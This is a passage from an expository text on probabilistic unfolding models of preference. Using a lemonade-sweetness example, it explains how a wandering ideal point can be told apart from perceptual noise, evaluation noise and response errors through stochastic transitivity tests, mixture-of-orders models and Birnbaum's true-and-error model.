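| Pair | Gap | Vacillation only | With perceptual noise, s = 1 | With evaluation noise, τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | .023 | .108 | .079 |
| A and C | 5 | .159 | .183 | .177 |
| B and C | 3 | .369 | .386 | .391 |
| A and D | 9 | .631 | .618 | .628 |
| B and D | 7 | .841 | .817 | .832 |
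| C and D | 4 | .977 | .963 | .963 |

Most of the changes are small, but they can distort the estimates considerably when the researcher does not know the options' positions. The normal method for three options, applied to A, B and C, should find that the gap between A and B is two-thirds of the gap between B and C. With this much perceptual noise, it estimates the AB gap at 1.8 times the BC gap, and with the evaluation noise, at 1.3 times. The error in the first row causes most of this, because the probability of .108 leads the method to place the midpoint of A and B closer to the mean ideal point than it is.

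Noise can also cause failures of the additivity test, which checks whether three sums of normal scores are equal. Under vacillation alone, all three were zero. With perceptual noise they are 0.55, 0.00 and 0.01, and with evaluation noise they are 0.37, 0.03 and 0.05. A taster with a normally distributed ideal point can therefore fail the test just because two of the glasses are similar.

### Two pairs with the same midpoint

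Suppose a researcher knows that the mean ideal point is 4 and offers the taster lemonades at 4.5 and 6.5. The taster chooses the less sweet one 84.1% of the time. The midpoint is 5.5 and the normal score is 1, so the apparent standard deviation is 1.5 and the apparent variance 2.25. With a gap of 2, the formula for evaluation noise gives

σ² + τ²/4 = 2.25.

The ideal point may vary with σ = 1.5 while the taster compares perfectly, or it may stay at 4 while the taster compares with noise of τ = 3. Countless combinations of the two fit equally well. Asking the question another thousand times would measure the 84.1% more precisely but would not help the researcher decide between these explanations.

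A second pair, at 1.5 and 9.5, has the same midpoint as the first but a gap of 8. Under vacillation alone, the probability of choosing the lower option is again .841. If the ideal point is fixed at 4, the lower option's advantage rises from 2 × 1.5 = 3 to 8 × 1.5 = 12. With τ = 3, the normal score rises from 1 to 4, and the taster chooses the lower option more than 99.9% of the time.

| Source of the variation | 4.5 and 6.5 | 1.5 and 9.5 |
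|---|---|---|
| Vacillation alone, σ = 1.5 | .841 | .841 |
| Evaluation noise alone, τ = 3 | .841 | above .999 |
| Perceptual noise alone, s = 1 | .907 | .983 |
| Vacillation and evaluation noise | .760 | .834 |
| Vacillation and perceptual noise | .767 | .817 |

With fifty replications of each pair, vacillation alone should produce about 42 choices of the lower option in each pair. If the occasions are independent, the probability of fifty out of fifty for the wide pair under vacillation alone is less than 1 in 5,000. Mixtures are harder to detect. In the row for vacillation and evaluation noise, the two probabilities differ by only 7 percentage points, which is 1.3 standard errors with a hundred replications of each pair.

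A researcher who has enough data and knows the mean ideal point can also use the two pairs to find the size of each component. In the mixture with evaluation noise, the apparent variance is 4.5 for the narrow pair and 2.39 for the wide one. The difference, 2.11, must equal τ²(1/4 − 1/64), so τ is 3. Subtracting 9/64 from 2.39 leaves 2.25 for σ².

Vacillation alone predicts equal probabilities for any shape of distribution, so the comparison doesn't require a normal one. This makes the equally spaced lemonades at 0, 3, 6 and 9 useful, although their inner and outer pairs seemed redundant under perfect perception. However, the common midpoint must not be at the median ideal point, because the probability there is one half under vacillation alone and, if the distribution is symmetric, remains one half under either kind of noise.

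A difference between the pairs shows that there is noise but not which kind, because the last two rows of the table are too similar to tell apart in practice. A narrow pair far from the ideal point separates the two kinds better. For lemonades at 12 and 14, a taster with evaluation noise of τ = 3 almost always chooses 12, since its advantage under the squared-distance rule is 18. A taster with perceptual noise of s = 1 chooses 12 only 92.1% of the time, because they confuse the two glasses the other 7.9%.

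The squared distance looks doubtful because it predicts that people compare two sickly drinks with more certainty than two pleasant ones an equal distance apart. If attraction falls with plain distance instead, the advantage of 12 over 14 is 2, the same as for 4.5 over 6.5. Brown reports that Yoshio Takane preferred the squared form because it is easier to handle algebraically and fitted data slightly better. Takane also worried that with plain distance, comparisons distinguish between people only within a limited range. Everyone whose ideal point lies below both options prefers the lower one by the same amount, which is the gap between the options.

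When noisy judgments depend on plain distance, pairs with the same midpoint also can't always distinguish evaluation noise from vacillation. For a steady ideal point of 4, the lower option is closer by 3 units in both the pair 3 and 8 and the pair 1.5 and 9.5. Evaluation noise would then produce equal probabilities for the two pairs, as vacillation does. The pair 4.5 and 6.5 avoids this problem because both options lie on the same side of 4, which reduces the lower option's advantage to 2 units.

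The design also requires the right scale. Suppose the taster experiences sweetness as the square root of the amount of sugar and compares distances on that scale. The taster is then indifferent between 4.5 and 6.5 at an ideal point of 5.45, but between 1.5 and 9.5 at 4.64. Vacillation alone would make the probability of choosing the lower option .834 in the narrow pair and .665 in the wide pair. Repeating the design with a midpoint on the other side of the mean ideal point is a sensible precaution, because noise makes the narrow pair less consistent on both sides, whereas this curvature makes the lower option in the wide pair less likely to be chosen on both sides.

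### How the main models explain inconsistent choices

Many models of noisy unfolding appeared in the three decades after Coombs and colleagues' 1961 paper. In *Evaluating probabilistic unfolding theories*, Bossuyt (1990) separates theories that start from an assumed mental process and those that start from regularities in the choice probabilities. Different mental processes can lead to the same regularities. The effect of the gap is a useful regularity for comparing the models because it determines whether the same-midpoint design can distinguish a model's noise from vacillation.

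It cannot do so for the model that Friedrich Sixtl published in 1973. Van Schuur and Stokman describe it as an application of the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. In the Rasch model, the log-odds that a person solves a test item equal the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. Sixtl's version treats each midpoint as an item, and "solving" it means choosing the upper option. The log-odds of that choice depend on how far the ideal point lies above the midpoint, not on the gap. A person with a steady ideal point of 4 and logistic noise therefore has the same choice probabilities for every pair as a noise-free person whose ideal point follows a logistic distribution around 4.

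Van Schuur and Stokman's 1979 model also treats midpoints as test items, but it does not specify a logistic curve. They reason that voters do not know exactly where the parties stand or where their own ideal lies. So they require only that a voter further to the right is more likely to choose the right-hand party in any pair, that a voter at the midpoint chooses each party half the time, and that the curves for different midpoints never cross. The researcher therefore does not have to guess the shape of the noise, but requiring that the curves never cross is a substantial assumption.

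Evaluation noise with squared distance violates it. With τ = 3, someone with a steady ideal point of 4 chooses C over B 69% of the time and D over A only 7% of the time, as the order of the midpoints would suggest. At an ideal point of 5, both probabilities are 93%. A and D are further apart than B and C, which makes their curve steeper, so beyond 5 the person chooses D over A more reliably than C over B, even though the midpoint of A and D is further to the right.

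DeSarbo and colleagues accept this dependence on the gap. By attributing all inconsistency to evaluation noise, they can estimate a separate ideal point for each consumer without replications, which the wandering ideal point model cannot do. However, a consumer who changes their mind will look like one who compares carelessly, and this mistake is hard to detect without replications.

David Andrich proposed two models of noisy preference. The first, in *A probabilistic IRT model for unfolding preference data* (1989), applies Thurstone's process of varying impressions to the squared distance between person and option. Andrich (1995), in *Hyperbolic Cosine Latent Trait Models for Unfolding Direct Responses and Pairwise Preferences*, instead derives the choice from two silent answers. Faced with two statements about capital punishment, a person first agrees or disagrees with each one privately.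 Someone who agrees with only one of them chooses it. Someone who agrees with both or with neither has to reconsider, and Andrich assumes that this leaves the relative chances of the two choices unchanged. If the statements have equally wide ranges of agreement, the result is

p(i over j) = cosh(y − xⱼ) / [cosh(y − xᵢ) + cosh(y − xⱼ)],

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, a symmetric function that is smallest at zero and grows exponentially in both directions.

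The formula is a compromise between the two distance rules, because the logarithm of cosh(d) is close to d²/2 when d is small and to d minus a constant when d is large. For a steady ideal point of 4, Andrich's model gives a probability of .845 that the person prefers 4.5 to 6.5, and .952 that they prefer 1.5 to 9.5. Moving both options in the second pair outward by the same amount would never raise the probability above .953. When both options lie far away on the same side of the ideal point, the probability approaches that of the Bradley–Terry model, so a choice between two sickly drinks a fixed distance apart does not become ever more certain as both get sweeter.

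| Model | What varies from answer to answer | What it assumes | Effect of a wider gap around the same midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering ideal point | The ideal point | Normal distribution, perfect judgment | None |
| Zinnes and Griggs | The ideal point and the perceived options | Normal distributions with a common variance | More consistent choices, up to a limit |
| Sixtl | The response to a midpoint | Logistic curve | None |
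| van Schuur and Stokman | The response to a midpoint | Rising curves that do not cross | None |
| DeSarbo and colleagues | The attraction of each option | Fixed ideal point, squared distance, normal error | More consistent choices, without limit |
| Andrich (1995) | Silent agreement with each option | Fixed ideal point, hyperbolic cosine | More consistent choices, up to a limit |

Andrich applied the 1995 model to 41 people who each compared ten pairs of statements once. Data like these can show how people differ, but not whether an individual would give the same ten answers if asked again.

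Judgments other than preferences also bear on the problem. Coombs, Greenberg and Zinnes called their 1961 model a *double law of comparative judgment* and intended it for judgments of similarity as well as preferences. Questions about the options themselves are useful because the answers don't depend on the ideal point. If the researcher asks which of A and B is sweeter, and the taster is right 92% of the time, then q is .92 and s must be about 1. The researcher can use this value in the perceptual-noise formula and subtract s²/2 from the apparent variance of very wide pairs, which leaves the variance of the ideal point itself.

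## Testing whether choices follow distance from an ideal point

The same-midpoint design can reveal noise only if the researcher already knows where the options lie. Without that knowledge, a researcher can still check whether the choice probabilities for the three pairs formed from three options are consistent with one another. Psychologists call the conditions for this consistency *stochastic transitivity*.

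### Three forms of stochastic transitivity

Suppose that a person chooses a over b at least half of the time, and b over c at least half of the time. Carroll and De Soete distinguish three conditions on how often the person then chooses a over c:

- The *weak* form requires at least half of the time.
- The *moderate* form requires at least the smaller of the other two probabilities.
- The *strong* form requires at least the larger of the two.

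If someone chooses a over b with probability .7 and b over c with probability .9, the probability of choosing a over c must be at least .5 under weak stochastic transitivity, .7 under the moderate form and .9 under the strong form. Carroll and De Soete consider the weak form too lenient, because it allows someone who chooses a over b and b over c 99% of the time to choose a over c only 51% of the time.

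A model satisfies the strong form if it gives each option a score and choice probability depends only on the difference between two scores. The lead of a over c is the lead of a over b plus the lead of b over c, so it is at least as large as either. Thurstone's Case V and the Bradley–Terry model are both models of this kind.

A moving ideal point violates the strong form. The taster whose ideal point has mean 4 and standard deviation 1.5 chooses C (at 5) over B (at 2) with probability .631, and B over A (at 0) with probability .977. The strong form requires a probability of at least .977 for C over A, but the actual probability is .841. The taster chooses B over A whenever the ideal point is above 1, but C over A only when it is above 2.5.

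The moderate form holds here because .841 exceeds .631. It also holds for any three options on one scale, whatever the shape of the distribution, because the midpoint of the outer two options always lies between the other two midpoints. The probability of choosing the lower option of the outer pair therefore lies between the corresponding probabilities for the other two pairs, which guarantees the moderate form. The strong form fails in two of the example's four triples, the one above and the one with A, B and D.

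If the ideal point stays at 4 and only the judgment is noisy, the strong form holds:

| What varies | C over B | B over A | C over A | Strong form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal point, σ = 1.5 | .631 | .977 | .841 | fails |
| Evaluation, τ = 3 | .691 | .977 | .994 | holds |
| Perception, s = 1 | .751 | .921 | .983 | holds |
| Ideal point and evaluation | .609 | .921 | .823 | fails |
| Ideal point and perception | .614 | .892 | .817 | fails |

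If the ideal point is steady, choices with evaluation noise satisfy the strong form in every triple, because each option's attraction acts as a score. Choices with perceptual noise also satisfy it, provided the noise is equally large for all options.

A person whose ideal point varies can still pass the test. Evaluation noise makes the choice of B over A less certain than that of C over A because the gap between A and B is smaller, and with τ above about 8.7 it would hide the violation completely. Limited data can also hide it. If each pair is presented fifty times and there is no evaluation noise, the expected counts are about 49 choices of B over A and 42 of C over A, a difference of 2.4 standard errors. With τ = 3, the expected difference falls to 1.5 standard errors.

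### Whether the violation requires a second dimension

Carroll and De Soete call more than one dimension almost a necessary condition for choices that satisfy the moderate form but not the strong one. In their example, a person is indifferent between holidays in Hawaii and Acapulco but would always choose Hawaii plus one dollar over Hawaii alone. Under the strong form, the person would also have to choose Hawaii plus one dollar over Acapulco every time, although a dollar should hardly affect that choice. They attribute the failure of the strong form to two dimensions, the type of holiday and the money.

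The same pattern can occur on one dimension, with glasses of lemonade that differ only in sweetness. The taster divides their choices evenly between glasses at 2 and 6, which are equally far from the mean ideal point on opposite sides. Adding a little sugar to the first glass, the equivalent of adding the dollar, moves it to 2.1. The taster chooses the sweetened glass over one at 2 on 90% of occasions, because their ideal point is usually above 2.05, but chooses it over the glass at 6 on only 51% of occasions.

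The claim is correct for attributes that people always want more of, and Carroll and De Soete's own *wandering vector* model shows why. In that model, the weights a person gives to the attributes vary from one choice to the next, and the person picks the option with the larger weighted total. With a single attribute, only the sign of its weight matters, so the probability of choosing the option with more of the attribute is the same for every pair, and the strong form holds. If preference instead peaks in the middle of the scale, this probability can differ between pairs.

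Choices can violate stochastic transitivity even when there is no ideal point and the options vary on only one dimension. In *Testable Conditions for Triads of Paired Comparison Choices*, Morrison (1963) relaxed the assumptions of Case V to obtain 42 models in which each option has a probability distribution on one dimension. Most of these models allow such violations. Suppose, for example, that a person judges three brands on quality alone, with average impressions of 0, 1 and 1.5. The person knows the first two brands well, so their impressions of these have a standard deviation of 0.3, compared with 3 for the third. They choose the second brand over the first 99% of the time and the third over the second 57% of the time, but the third over the first only 69% of the time.

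A violation of the strong form therefore has at least three possible explanations: the ideal point moves, the choices depend on a second dimension, or the person judges some options more precisely than others. Morrison warned researchers against rejecting a condition just because circular triads are frequent, unless they can predict which options will produce the violations.

On one scale, the weak form must hold, because the option a person chooses more often from any pair is the one nearer their median ideal point. It can fail in a plane, where a person could have the preference orders a b c, b c a and c a b on one third of occasions each. They would then choose a over b, b over c and c over a, each two thirds of the time. Because the person has a transitive order on every occasion, violating the weak form does not imply intransitive preferences, as *Transitivity of preferences* argues.

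Morrison suggested testing the weak form together with the *triangular condition*, under which the probability of choosing a over c cannot exceed the probability of choosing a over b plus the probability of choosing b over c. The condition holds because any order that places a above c must also place a above b or b above c. The person with the three rotating orders passes this part of the test, since they choose a over c one third of the time and the sum of the other two probabilities is four thirds.

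### One-sided and two-sided pairs

Unfolding theory can make the kind of prediction Morrison asked for. A pair is *one-sided* if both options lie on the same side of the ideal point and *two-sided* if they lie on opposite sides. Coombs called these pairs *unilateral* and *bilateral*. If the ideal point is 4, the pairs AB and CD are one-sided and the other four are two-sided.

Coombs expected more inconsistency in two-sided pairs. A and B are a one-sided pair, so if the ideal point moves from 4 to 3, both become 1 unit closer and B is still 2 units closer than A. In a two-sided pair, the same movement brings one option closer and takes the other further away, so the difference between their distances changes by 2 units.

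To compare the two types fairly, the researcher should use options at the same distances from the mean ideal point. Lemonades at 0 and 2 are 4 and 2 units away from it on the same side. Lemonades at 0 and 6 are also 4 and 2 units away, but on opposite sides. In general, if the distances are d₁ and d₂, with d₁ the smaller, the midpoint is (d₁ + d₂)/2 from the mean in the one-sided pair but only (d₂ − d₁)/2 in the two-sided pair. The ideal point therefore crosses the second midpoint more often. The probabilities of choosing the glass closer to the mean are:

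| What varies | One-sided pair, 0 and 2 | Two-sided pair, 0 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal point, σ = 1.5 | .977 | .748 |
| Ideal point and evaluation, τ = 3 | .921 | .736 |
| Ideal point and perception, s = 1 | .892 | .727 |
| Evaluation alone, τ = 3 | .977 | .977 |
| Perception alone, s = 1 | .921 | .921 |

The last two rows make this comparison useful. If the ideal point is steady, evaluation noise gives equal probabilities because it depends only on the two distances. Perceptual noise also gives equal probabilities, because the taster is as likely to confuse the order of the glasses in the one-sided pair as to misjudge the midpoint in the two-sided pair.

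The researcher can test this without knowing the positions, by finding two options that the taster chooses between equally often, such as the glasses at 2 and 6, and comparing each with a third. Under any score model, the two options must have the same score, so they must beat the third equally often. If they don't, the ideal point may be moving, or the two glasses may differ in perceptual noise. To rule out unequal noise, the researcher can ask which glass is sweeter and check that the taster judges both glasses equally precisely.

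Transitivity also depends on whether the options lie on one side of the mean ideal point or on both. With vacillation and perceptual noise of s = 1, the taster chooses 1 over 0 with probability .751, 2 over 1 with .726 and 2 over 0 with .892. These three options all lie to the left of the mean ideal point, and the choices satisfy the strong form of transitivity. The same taster violates the strong form when choosing among A, B and C, which lie on both sides of the mean ideal point.

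In 1958 Coombs published an experiment on inconsistency in people's preferences among shades of gray. Shades of gray suit an unfolding model because a person can find them too light or too dark. Most researchers treated inconsistent answers as error to average away, but in a 1959 chapter Coombs proposed using inconsistency to measure psychological distance.

Petrusic (1966), in *Latency, stochastic dominance, and laterality effects*, extended the idea to how long people take to choose. Petrusic defined transitivity for response times and found that it accurately reflected the transitivity of choice probabilities. Both measures showed the effects of one-sided and two-sided arrangements that Coombs's theory predicts.

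Response times add information because a choice shows only which option the person prefers, while a slow answer can indicate that the preference is slight. Suppose the taster hesitates whenever the two glasses' distances from the ideal point differ by less than 1 unit. With glasses at 0 and 6, the taster hesitates when the ideal point lies between 2.5 and 3.5, which happens on 21% of occasions. With glasses at 0 and 2, the taster hesitates on only 4%. Two-sided pairs should therefore produce more slow answers as well as more reversals.

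Petrusic found the effects in judgments as well as preferences, so they are not specific to taste. A person who compares two things with a remembered standard could show the effects if that standard drifted.

### A test with celebrities

The best-documented comparison of the wandering ideal point model with Thurstone's Case V uses the 234 undergraduates' choices among nine celebrities. David Rumelhart and James Greeno published these data in 1971 and concluded that the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity.

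Carroll and De Soete fitted several models to the same table of choice proportions by maximum likelihood so they could compare them statistically. Case V did not fit well. The wandering ideal point model fitted better than the wandering vector model, and its two-dimensional version represented the data best. Letting the ideal point vary more in some directions than in others did not improve the fit significantly.

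This result agrees with the violation Rumelhart and Greeno found. The wandering ideal point model divides one option's average advantage over another by the distance between them. Carroll and De Soete cite a proof by Halff (1976) that models of this kind satisfy the moderate form, but these models need not satisfy the strong form. Two celebrities can therefore be equally popular on average and still have different chances of being chosen over a third, depending on how much each resembles the third.

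However, the comparison doesn't show that only a moving ideal point can explain the choices. Carroll and De Soete also fitted a model that replaces the plane with a tree. The celebrities and the average student are at the ends of its branches, and the distance between any two of them is the length of the path between them. The probability of choosing j over k depends on how much closer the student is to j than to k, divided by the square root of the distance from j to k. In this model, choices vary because the branch lengths vary, not because an ideal point moves through a continuous space.

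The tree led to largely the same conclusions. It separated the politicians from the entertainers and placed the ideal point closest to Lyndon Johnson. But it placed Brigitte Bardot closer to the male athletes than to the other two film stars, which casts doubt on reading the plane's second dimension as gender. The data cannot separate gender from profession, because all the film stars were women and all the athletes were men.

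The failure of Case V is therefore better supported than any particular replacement for it. The violation could also come from pooling the students.

### When liking falls faster on one side

The distance rule assumes that liking falls equally fast on both sides of the ideal point. Suppose instead that each unit of missing sweetness bothers the taster three times as much as each unit of excess. With an ideal point y between two options i and j, where i is the lower one, the taster is indifferent when

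3(y − xᵢ) = xⱼ − y, which gives y = (3xᵢ + xⱼ)/4.

For B and C, the point of indifference is now 2.75 instead of 3.5. If missing sweetness has weight a and excess sweetness has weight b, the point of indifference lies below the midpoint by

g(a − b)/(2(a + b)),

where g is the gap. With weights of 3 and 1, the shift is a quarter of the gap, so it is largest for A and D. If the ideal point has its usual distribution, the probabilities of choosing the lower option become:

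| Pair | Midpoint | Point of indifference | Probability with equal weights | Probability with weights 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.5 | .023 | .010 |
| A and C | 2.5 | 1.25 | .159 | .033 |
| B and C | 3.5 | 2.75 | .369 | .202 |
| A and D | 4.5 | 2.25 | .631 | .122 |
| B and D | 5.5 | 3.75 | .841 | .434 |
| C and D | 7 | 6 | .977 | .909 |

A researcher who knows the positions can tell that people are not choosing by distance. The midpoint of A and D lies to the right of the midpoint of B and C, so if people chose by distance, the probability of choosing the lower option would be higher for A and D, whatever the distribution of ideal points. Instead, it is lower. Milder asymmetry, such as weights of 1.5 and 1, is harder to notice because the six points of indifference have the same order as the midpoints.

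The order A, B, C, D still passes the check on rows and columns. But because .202 is greater than .122, a researcher who doesn't know the positions would wrongly infer that the BC midpoint lies to the right of the AD midpoint, and therefore that the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between C and D. The gap between A and B is actually half as large as the gap between C and D.

Checking stochastic transitivity does not reveal the mistake. The taster now chooses C over B with probability .798, B over A with .990 and C over A with .967, which again satisfies the moderate form and breaks the strong one. The additivity test does fail, since the three sums of normal scores are −1, −2 and −2. But the last two sums are equal, as they are under Case V, so a researcher could conclude that the taster has no ideal point. The researcher can avoid this error by checking whether the normal scores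 add up along a chain, as Case V requires. Here they do not, since the scores for A and B and for B and C add up to −3.17, while the score for A and C is −1.83.

When both options are too sour, the sweeter one is better, even if liking falls faster on one side of the ideal point than on the other. Choices in such one-sided pairs can therefore test whether preferences have a single peak. Testing whether liking falls equally fast in both directions requires two-sided pairs, where one option is too sour and the other too sweet.

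### Choices between budgets

Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, ran both kinds of test in Israel. Each participant first stated how they would ideally divide a public budget, usually among three areas such as defence, education and health. They then chose between pairs of budgets that differed from this ideal. The researchers excluded anyone who rejected their own stated ideal in either of two attention checks.

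The test for a single peak used pairs of budgets. In each pair, one budget was closer to the ideal in at least one area and no farther from it in any other, and the two were never on opposite sides of the ideal in any area. For someone whose ideal is 40, 30 and 30, for example, 50, 30 and 20 is closer in this sense than 60, 30 and 10. These pairs are equivalent to one-sided pairs on a line. Of 87 participants, 66 always chose the closer budget, and another 13 did so in 90% of their choices.

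Another group of 61 participants answered questions that tested whether increases and cuts of the same size matter equally. For example, someone whose ideal is 30, 30 and 40 might compare 50, 34 and 16 with 20, 25 and 55. Reversing every change from the ideal turns these options into 10, 26 and 64 and 40, 35 and 25. If the direction of a change doesn't matter, someone who prefers the first option in the original pair should also prefer the first in the reversed pair. Only 3 participants chose consistently in all six sets of questions, and 14 more did so in five. If all 61 had answered at random, about 1 would have been consistent in all six sets and about 6 in five.

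Occasional slips cannot explain such a large difference between the two tests if they were equally likely on both. If 76% of people answer ten single-peak questions without an error, the error rate is about 3% per answer. At that rate, roughly 43 of the 61 participants should have passed the symmetry test completely if their preferences were symmetric. But the symmetry questions were probably harder, since they sometimes compared budgets almost equally far from the ideal.

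A moving ideal point could also contribute to the difference. If a participant's ideal shifted slightly during the poll, their choices between two budgets on the same side of it would rarely change, but choices between budgets on opposite sides could easily reverse. This difference between one-sided and two-sided pairs, which Coombs predicted, would then account for part of what looks like asymmetry. The researchers treated the stated ideal as fixed, so they could not separate the effect of a shifting ideal from actual asymmetry.

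A simple correction for asymmetry did not work either. Amster and colleagues asked another 65 participants to choose between a large change in one area, balanced by two small changes in the others, and the same pattern with every sign reversed. If cuts had one fixed weight and increases another, as in the lemonade example, each participant would have given the same type of answer to all twelve questions, but none did. For 35 of the 65, the preference within each area stayed the same or switched only once as the changes grew. This suggests that the balance between cuts and increases depends on the area and on the size of the change.

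Participants also seemed to care which area received the money. The researchers selected 31 participants who had assigned the same amount to two areas, and asked them to choose between budgets that moved money from one of these areas to the other. Someone with an ideal of 40, 30 and 30 might compare 40, 15 and 45 with 40, 45 and 15. The two budgets are equally far from the ideal, so a person who cared only about distance would be indifferent. But 13 of the 31 favoured the same area in all ten questions, which a person choosing at random would do only about once in 500 times.

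Amster and colleagues conclude that people respond to which area changes as well as to the size of the change. That is plausible, but rounding could also explain the result, because participants had to state their ideal in multiples of 5. Someone who wanted 40, 32 and 28 would have entered 40, 30 and 30. This person would then always have favoured the second area over the third, even if they judged every budget purely by its distance from their true ideal.

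## Telling a changed preference from a response error

If the taster chooses C over B on Monday and B over C on Thursday, either the ideal point has crossed the midpoint of B and C or one of the answers was a response error, or slip. Both explanations can produce the same choice proportions. Suppose lemonades A and D are at 0 and 9. If the taster's ideal point varies with mean 4 and standard deviation 1.5, they choose A over D 63.1% of the time without any slips. Someone with a steady ideal point of 4 always prefers A to D, but would also choose A 63.1% of the time if 36.9% of their answers were slips. A person with the steady order C B A D would reproduce the choice probabilities for all six pairs with slip rates of 2.3% for AB and CD, 15.9% for AC and BD, and 36.9% for BC and AD.

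A slip rate of 37% is hard to believe, but smaller rates fit the data equally well. If the taster slips in 10% of answers, they must prefer A on 66.4% of occasions to choose it 63.1% of the time. Any slip rate from 0 to 36.9% can produce the same 63.1% if the taster prefers A often enough, so the researcher needs either an assumption or another kind of data to tell slips from changes in preference.

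### Choices from a mixture of orders

In *Transitivity of preferences*, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober assume that all inconsistency comes from changing preferences. In their *mixture model*, a person always has a transitive order of the options, but that order can change from one moment to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is the total probability of the orders that place x above y.

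Their illustration amounts to an unfolding model. A doctoral student, Jim, meets his advisor three times a week and always offers her a choice of two meeting places. She chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each in 20 of 30 cases. Jim doubts her rationality until she explains that she always picks the place closer to where she has just taught, and that she teaches next to a different one on each of the three days. Her ideal point therefore changes from day to day, and her preference order changes with it. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity even though distance determines every one of them.

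Mixtures of orders must still obey the *triangle inequality*:

p(x over y) + p(y over z) − p(x over z) ≤ 1

This is Morrison's triangular condition in a different arrangement. Every single order satisfies it, so any average of orders does too.

For Jim's advisor the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1. Another student, Bob, has an advisor who chooses the first place over the second 90% of the time, the second over the third 90% of the time, and the first over the third only 70% of the time. The left side is now 1.1, so no mixture of orders can produce these choices. For a mixture to fit, Bob's advisor would have to choose the first place over the third at least 80% of the time. With up to five options, probabilities that satisfy the inequality for every triple always fit some mixture of orders. Larger sets need further conditions.

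An ideal point that moves along one scale also produces a mixture of preference orders, but it allows far fewer of them. With four lemonades, only 7 of the 24 orders can occur, which makes the model easier to refute. On a line, only the two end options can come last, but each of the advisor's three meeting places comes last on one of the days. Her choices are consistent with the mixture model, but they rule out an ideal point that moves along a line, unless some of them reflect noise or slips.

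The short list also lets the researcher work out how often the person holds each order. If the person's choices split evenly within all six pairs of lemonades, they could hold each of the 24 possible orders equally often, but if every order has to fit a single scale, they must hold A B C D half of the time and D C B A the other half.

### Tversky's gambles

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober used the triangle inequality to re-examine the best-known evidence for circular preferences, an experiment Tversky published in 1969. Eight students chose between pairs of gambles from a set of five, in which larger prizes came with smaller chances of winning. Each student answered each of the ten pairs 20 times, with unrelated pairs in between. Tversky argued that some people go by the prize when the chances of winning are close but by the chance when the difference is large, which can make their preferences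 circular. He tested weak stochastic transitivity and concluded that individuals could be intransitive.

In the reanalysis, six of the eight students had choice proportions that violated at least one triangle inequality. Sampling error could plausibly explain most of these violations. One student's result was clearly significant (p = .01), and another's p value rounded to .05. Tversky had selected the eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to circular choices, so one clear violation among them is weak evidence that circular preferences are common.

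Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober also analysed 107 data sets that pooled the answers of many people. Twelve had proportions that did not fit a mixture of orders, and four of these failures were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students they had not preselected, using three sets of five gambles and 20 answers per pair. One student violated the model significantly, in two of the three sets. In an earlier experiment by another researcher, 4 of 12 birds showed significant violations.

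The test is fairly powerful against sets of probabilities that the mixture model excludes. In simulations with 20 answers per pair, it rejected the model for 77% of 1,000 such sets chosen at random. This rate does not apply to circular preferences whose average happens to satisfy the inequality.

*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives an example. In 66 of 100 rounds, a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the other 34, all three preferences are reversed. The person's preferences are never transitive, yet the left side of the triangle inequality is .66 + .66 − .34 = .98. The proportions are almost the same as those of Jim's advisor, whose preferences are always transitive.

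A mixture restricted to a single scale could not produce this person's proportions, because they violate weak stochastic transitivity, but the restriction does not solve the problem in general. Suppose someone's choices form one circle a third of the time, the opposite circle another third, and follow the order X Y Z the rest of the time. They choose X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z two thirds of the time each. An ideal point that lies to the left of all three midpoints two thirds of the time, and to the right of them otherwise, gives the same proportions.

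The inequality can also fail when preferences are transitive. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) describes a person with one steady order who slips 10% of the time on two of the pairs and 30% of the time on the pair of the best and worst options. This person's choice proportions are .9, .9 and .7, the same as those of Bob's advisor. The advisor may therefore have had a stable order and answered one kind of question carelessly. Slips that are equally frequent on all three pairs can't cause this failure, because they only move the sum toward the middle of its allowed range.

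### Asking twice in the same session

Birnbaum's *true-and-error model* distinguishes changed preferences from errors by assuming that a person's preferences stay the same during a short session but may change between sessions. The researcher asks every question twice in each session, with other questions in between. If the two answers differ, one of them must be an error.

Let p be the proportion of sessions in which the taster prefers B to C, and e the probability of an error in any one answer. Errors are independent of one another and of the preference. The probabilities for the two answers in a session are then:

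- B both times: p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²
- C both times: pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²
- one of each: 2e(1 − e)

The last expression does not contain p, because a reversal requires exactly one error whichever glass the taster prefers. The frequency of reversals therefore determines e. If the taster reverses in 10% of sessions, then 2e(1 − e) = .10, and

e = (1 − √(1 − .20))/2 ≈ .053.

The error rate is a little over half the reversal rate, since an error in either answer produces a reversal.

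Suppose that the taster chooses B in 70% of all answers. Some of these are errors, and some choices of C are errors too, so .70 = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. Solving for p gives

p = (.70 − e)/(1 − 2e) ≈ .72.

Response errors move a choice proportion towards one half, so correcting for them moves it further from one half. In this example, the taster chooses B both times in 65% of sessions, chooses C both times in 25%, and reverses in the other 10%. If the two answers were independent, each with a 70% chance of B, the taster would reverse in 42% of sessions.

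Estimating the error rate takes a lot of data. With 30 sessions, the researcher expects only three reversals, and the 95% confidence interval for the error rate then runs from about 1% to 16%. Schramm (2020), in *The individual true and error model*, notes that such experiments often need several sessions of an hour or more. In one set of his simulations, with 15 people each answering 12 rounds of questions, a method that assumed people were somewhat similar reduced the mean squared error of the estimated preference shares by about a third.

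Birnbaum counts misreading, faulty memory and random variation in evaluating the options as errors, along with slips such as picking up the wrong glass. He prefers the image of a trembling brain to that of a trembling hand. Perceptual and evaluation noise therefore count as errors if they vary from one answer to the next. The model has no scale, and as Schramm points out, it can represent two nearly equal options either by changing preferences or by a high error rate, depending on the reversals within and between sessions.

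With three pairs, each presented twice, a session can produce 64 patterns of answers. From the frequencies of these patterns, the researcher estimates a separate error rate for each pair and the shares of eight underlying patterns of preference, two of them circular. To test transitivity, the researcher checks whether the model fits significantly worse when both circular shares are set to zero.

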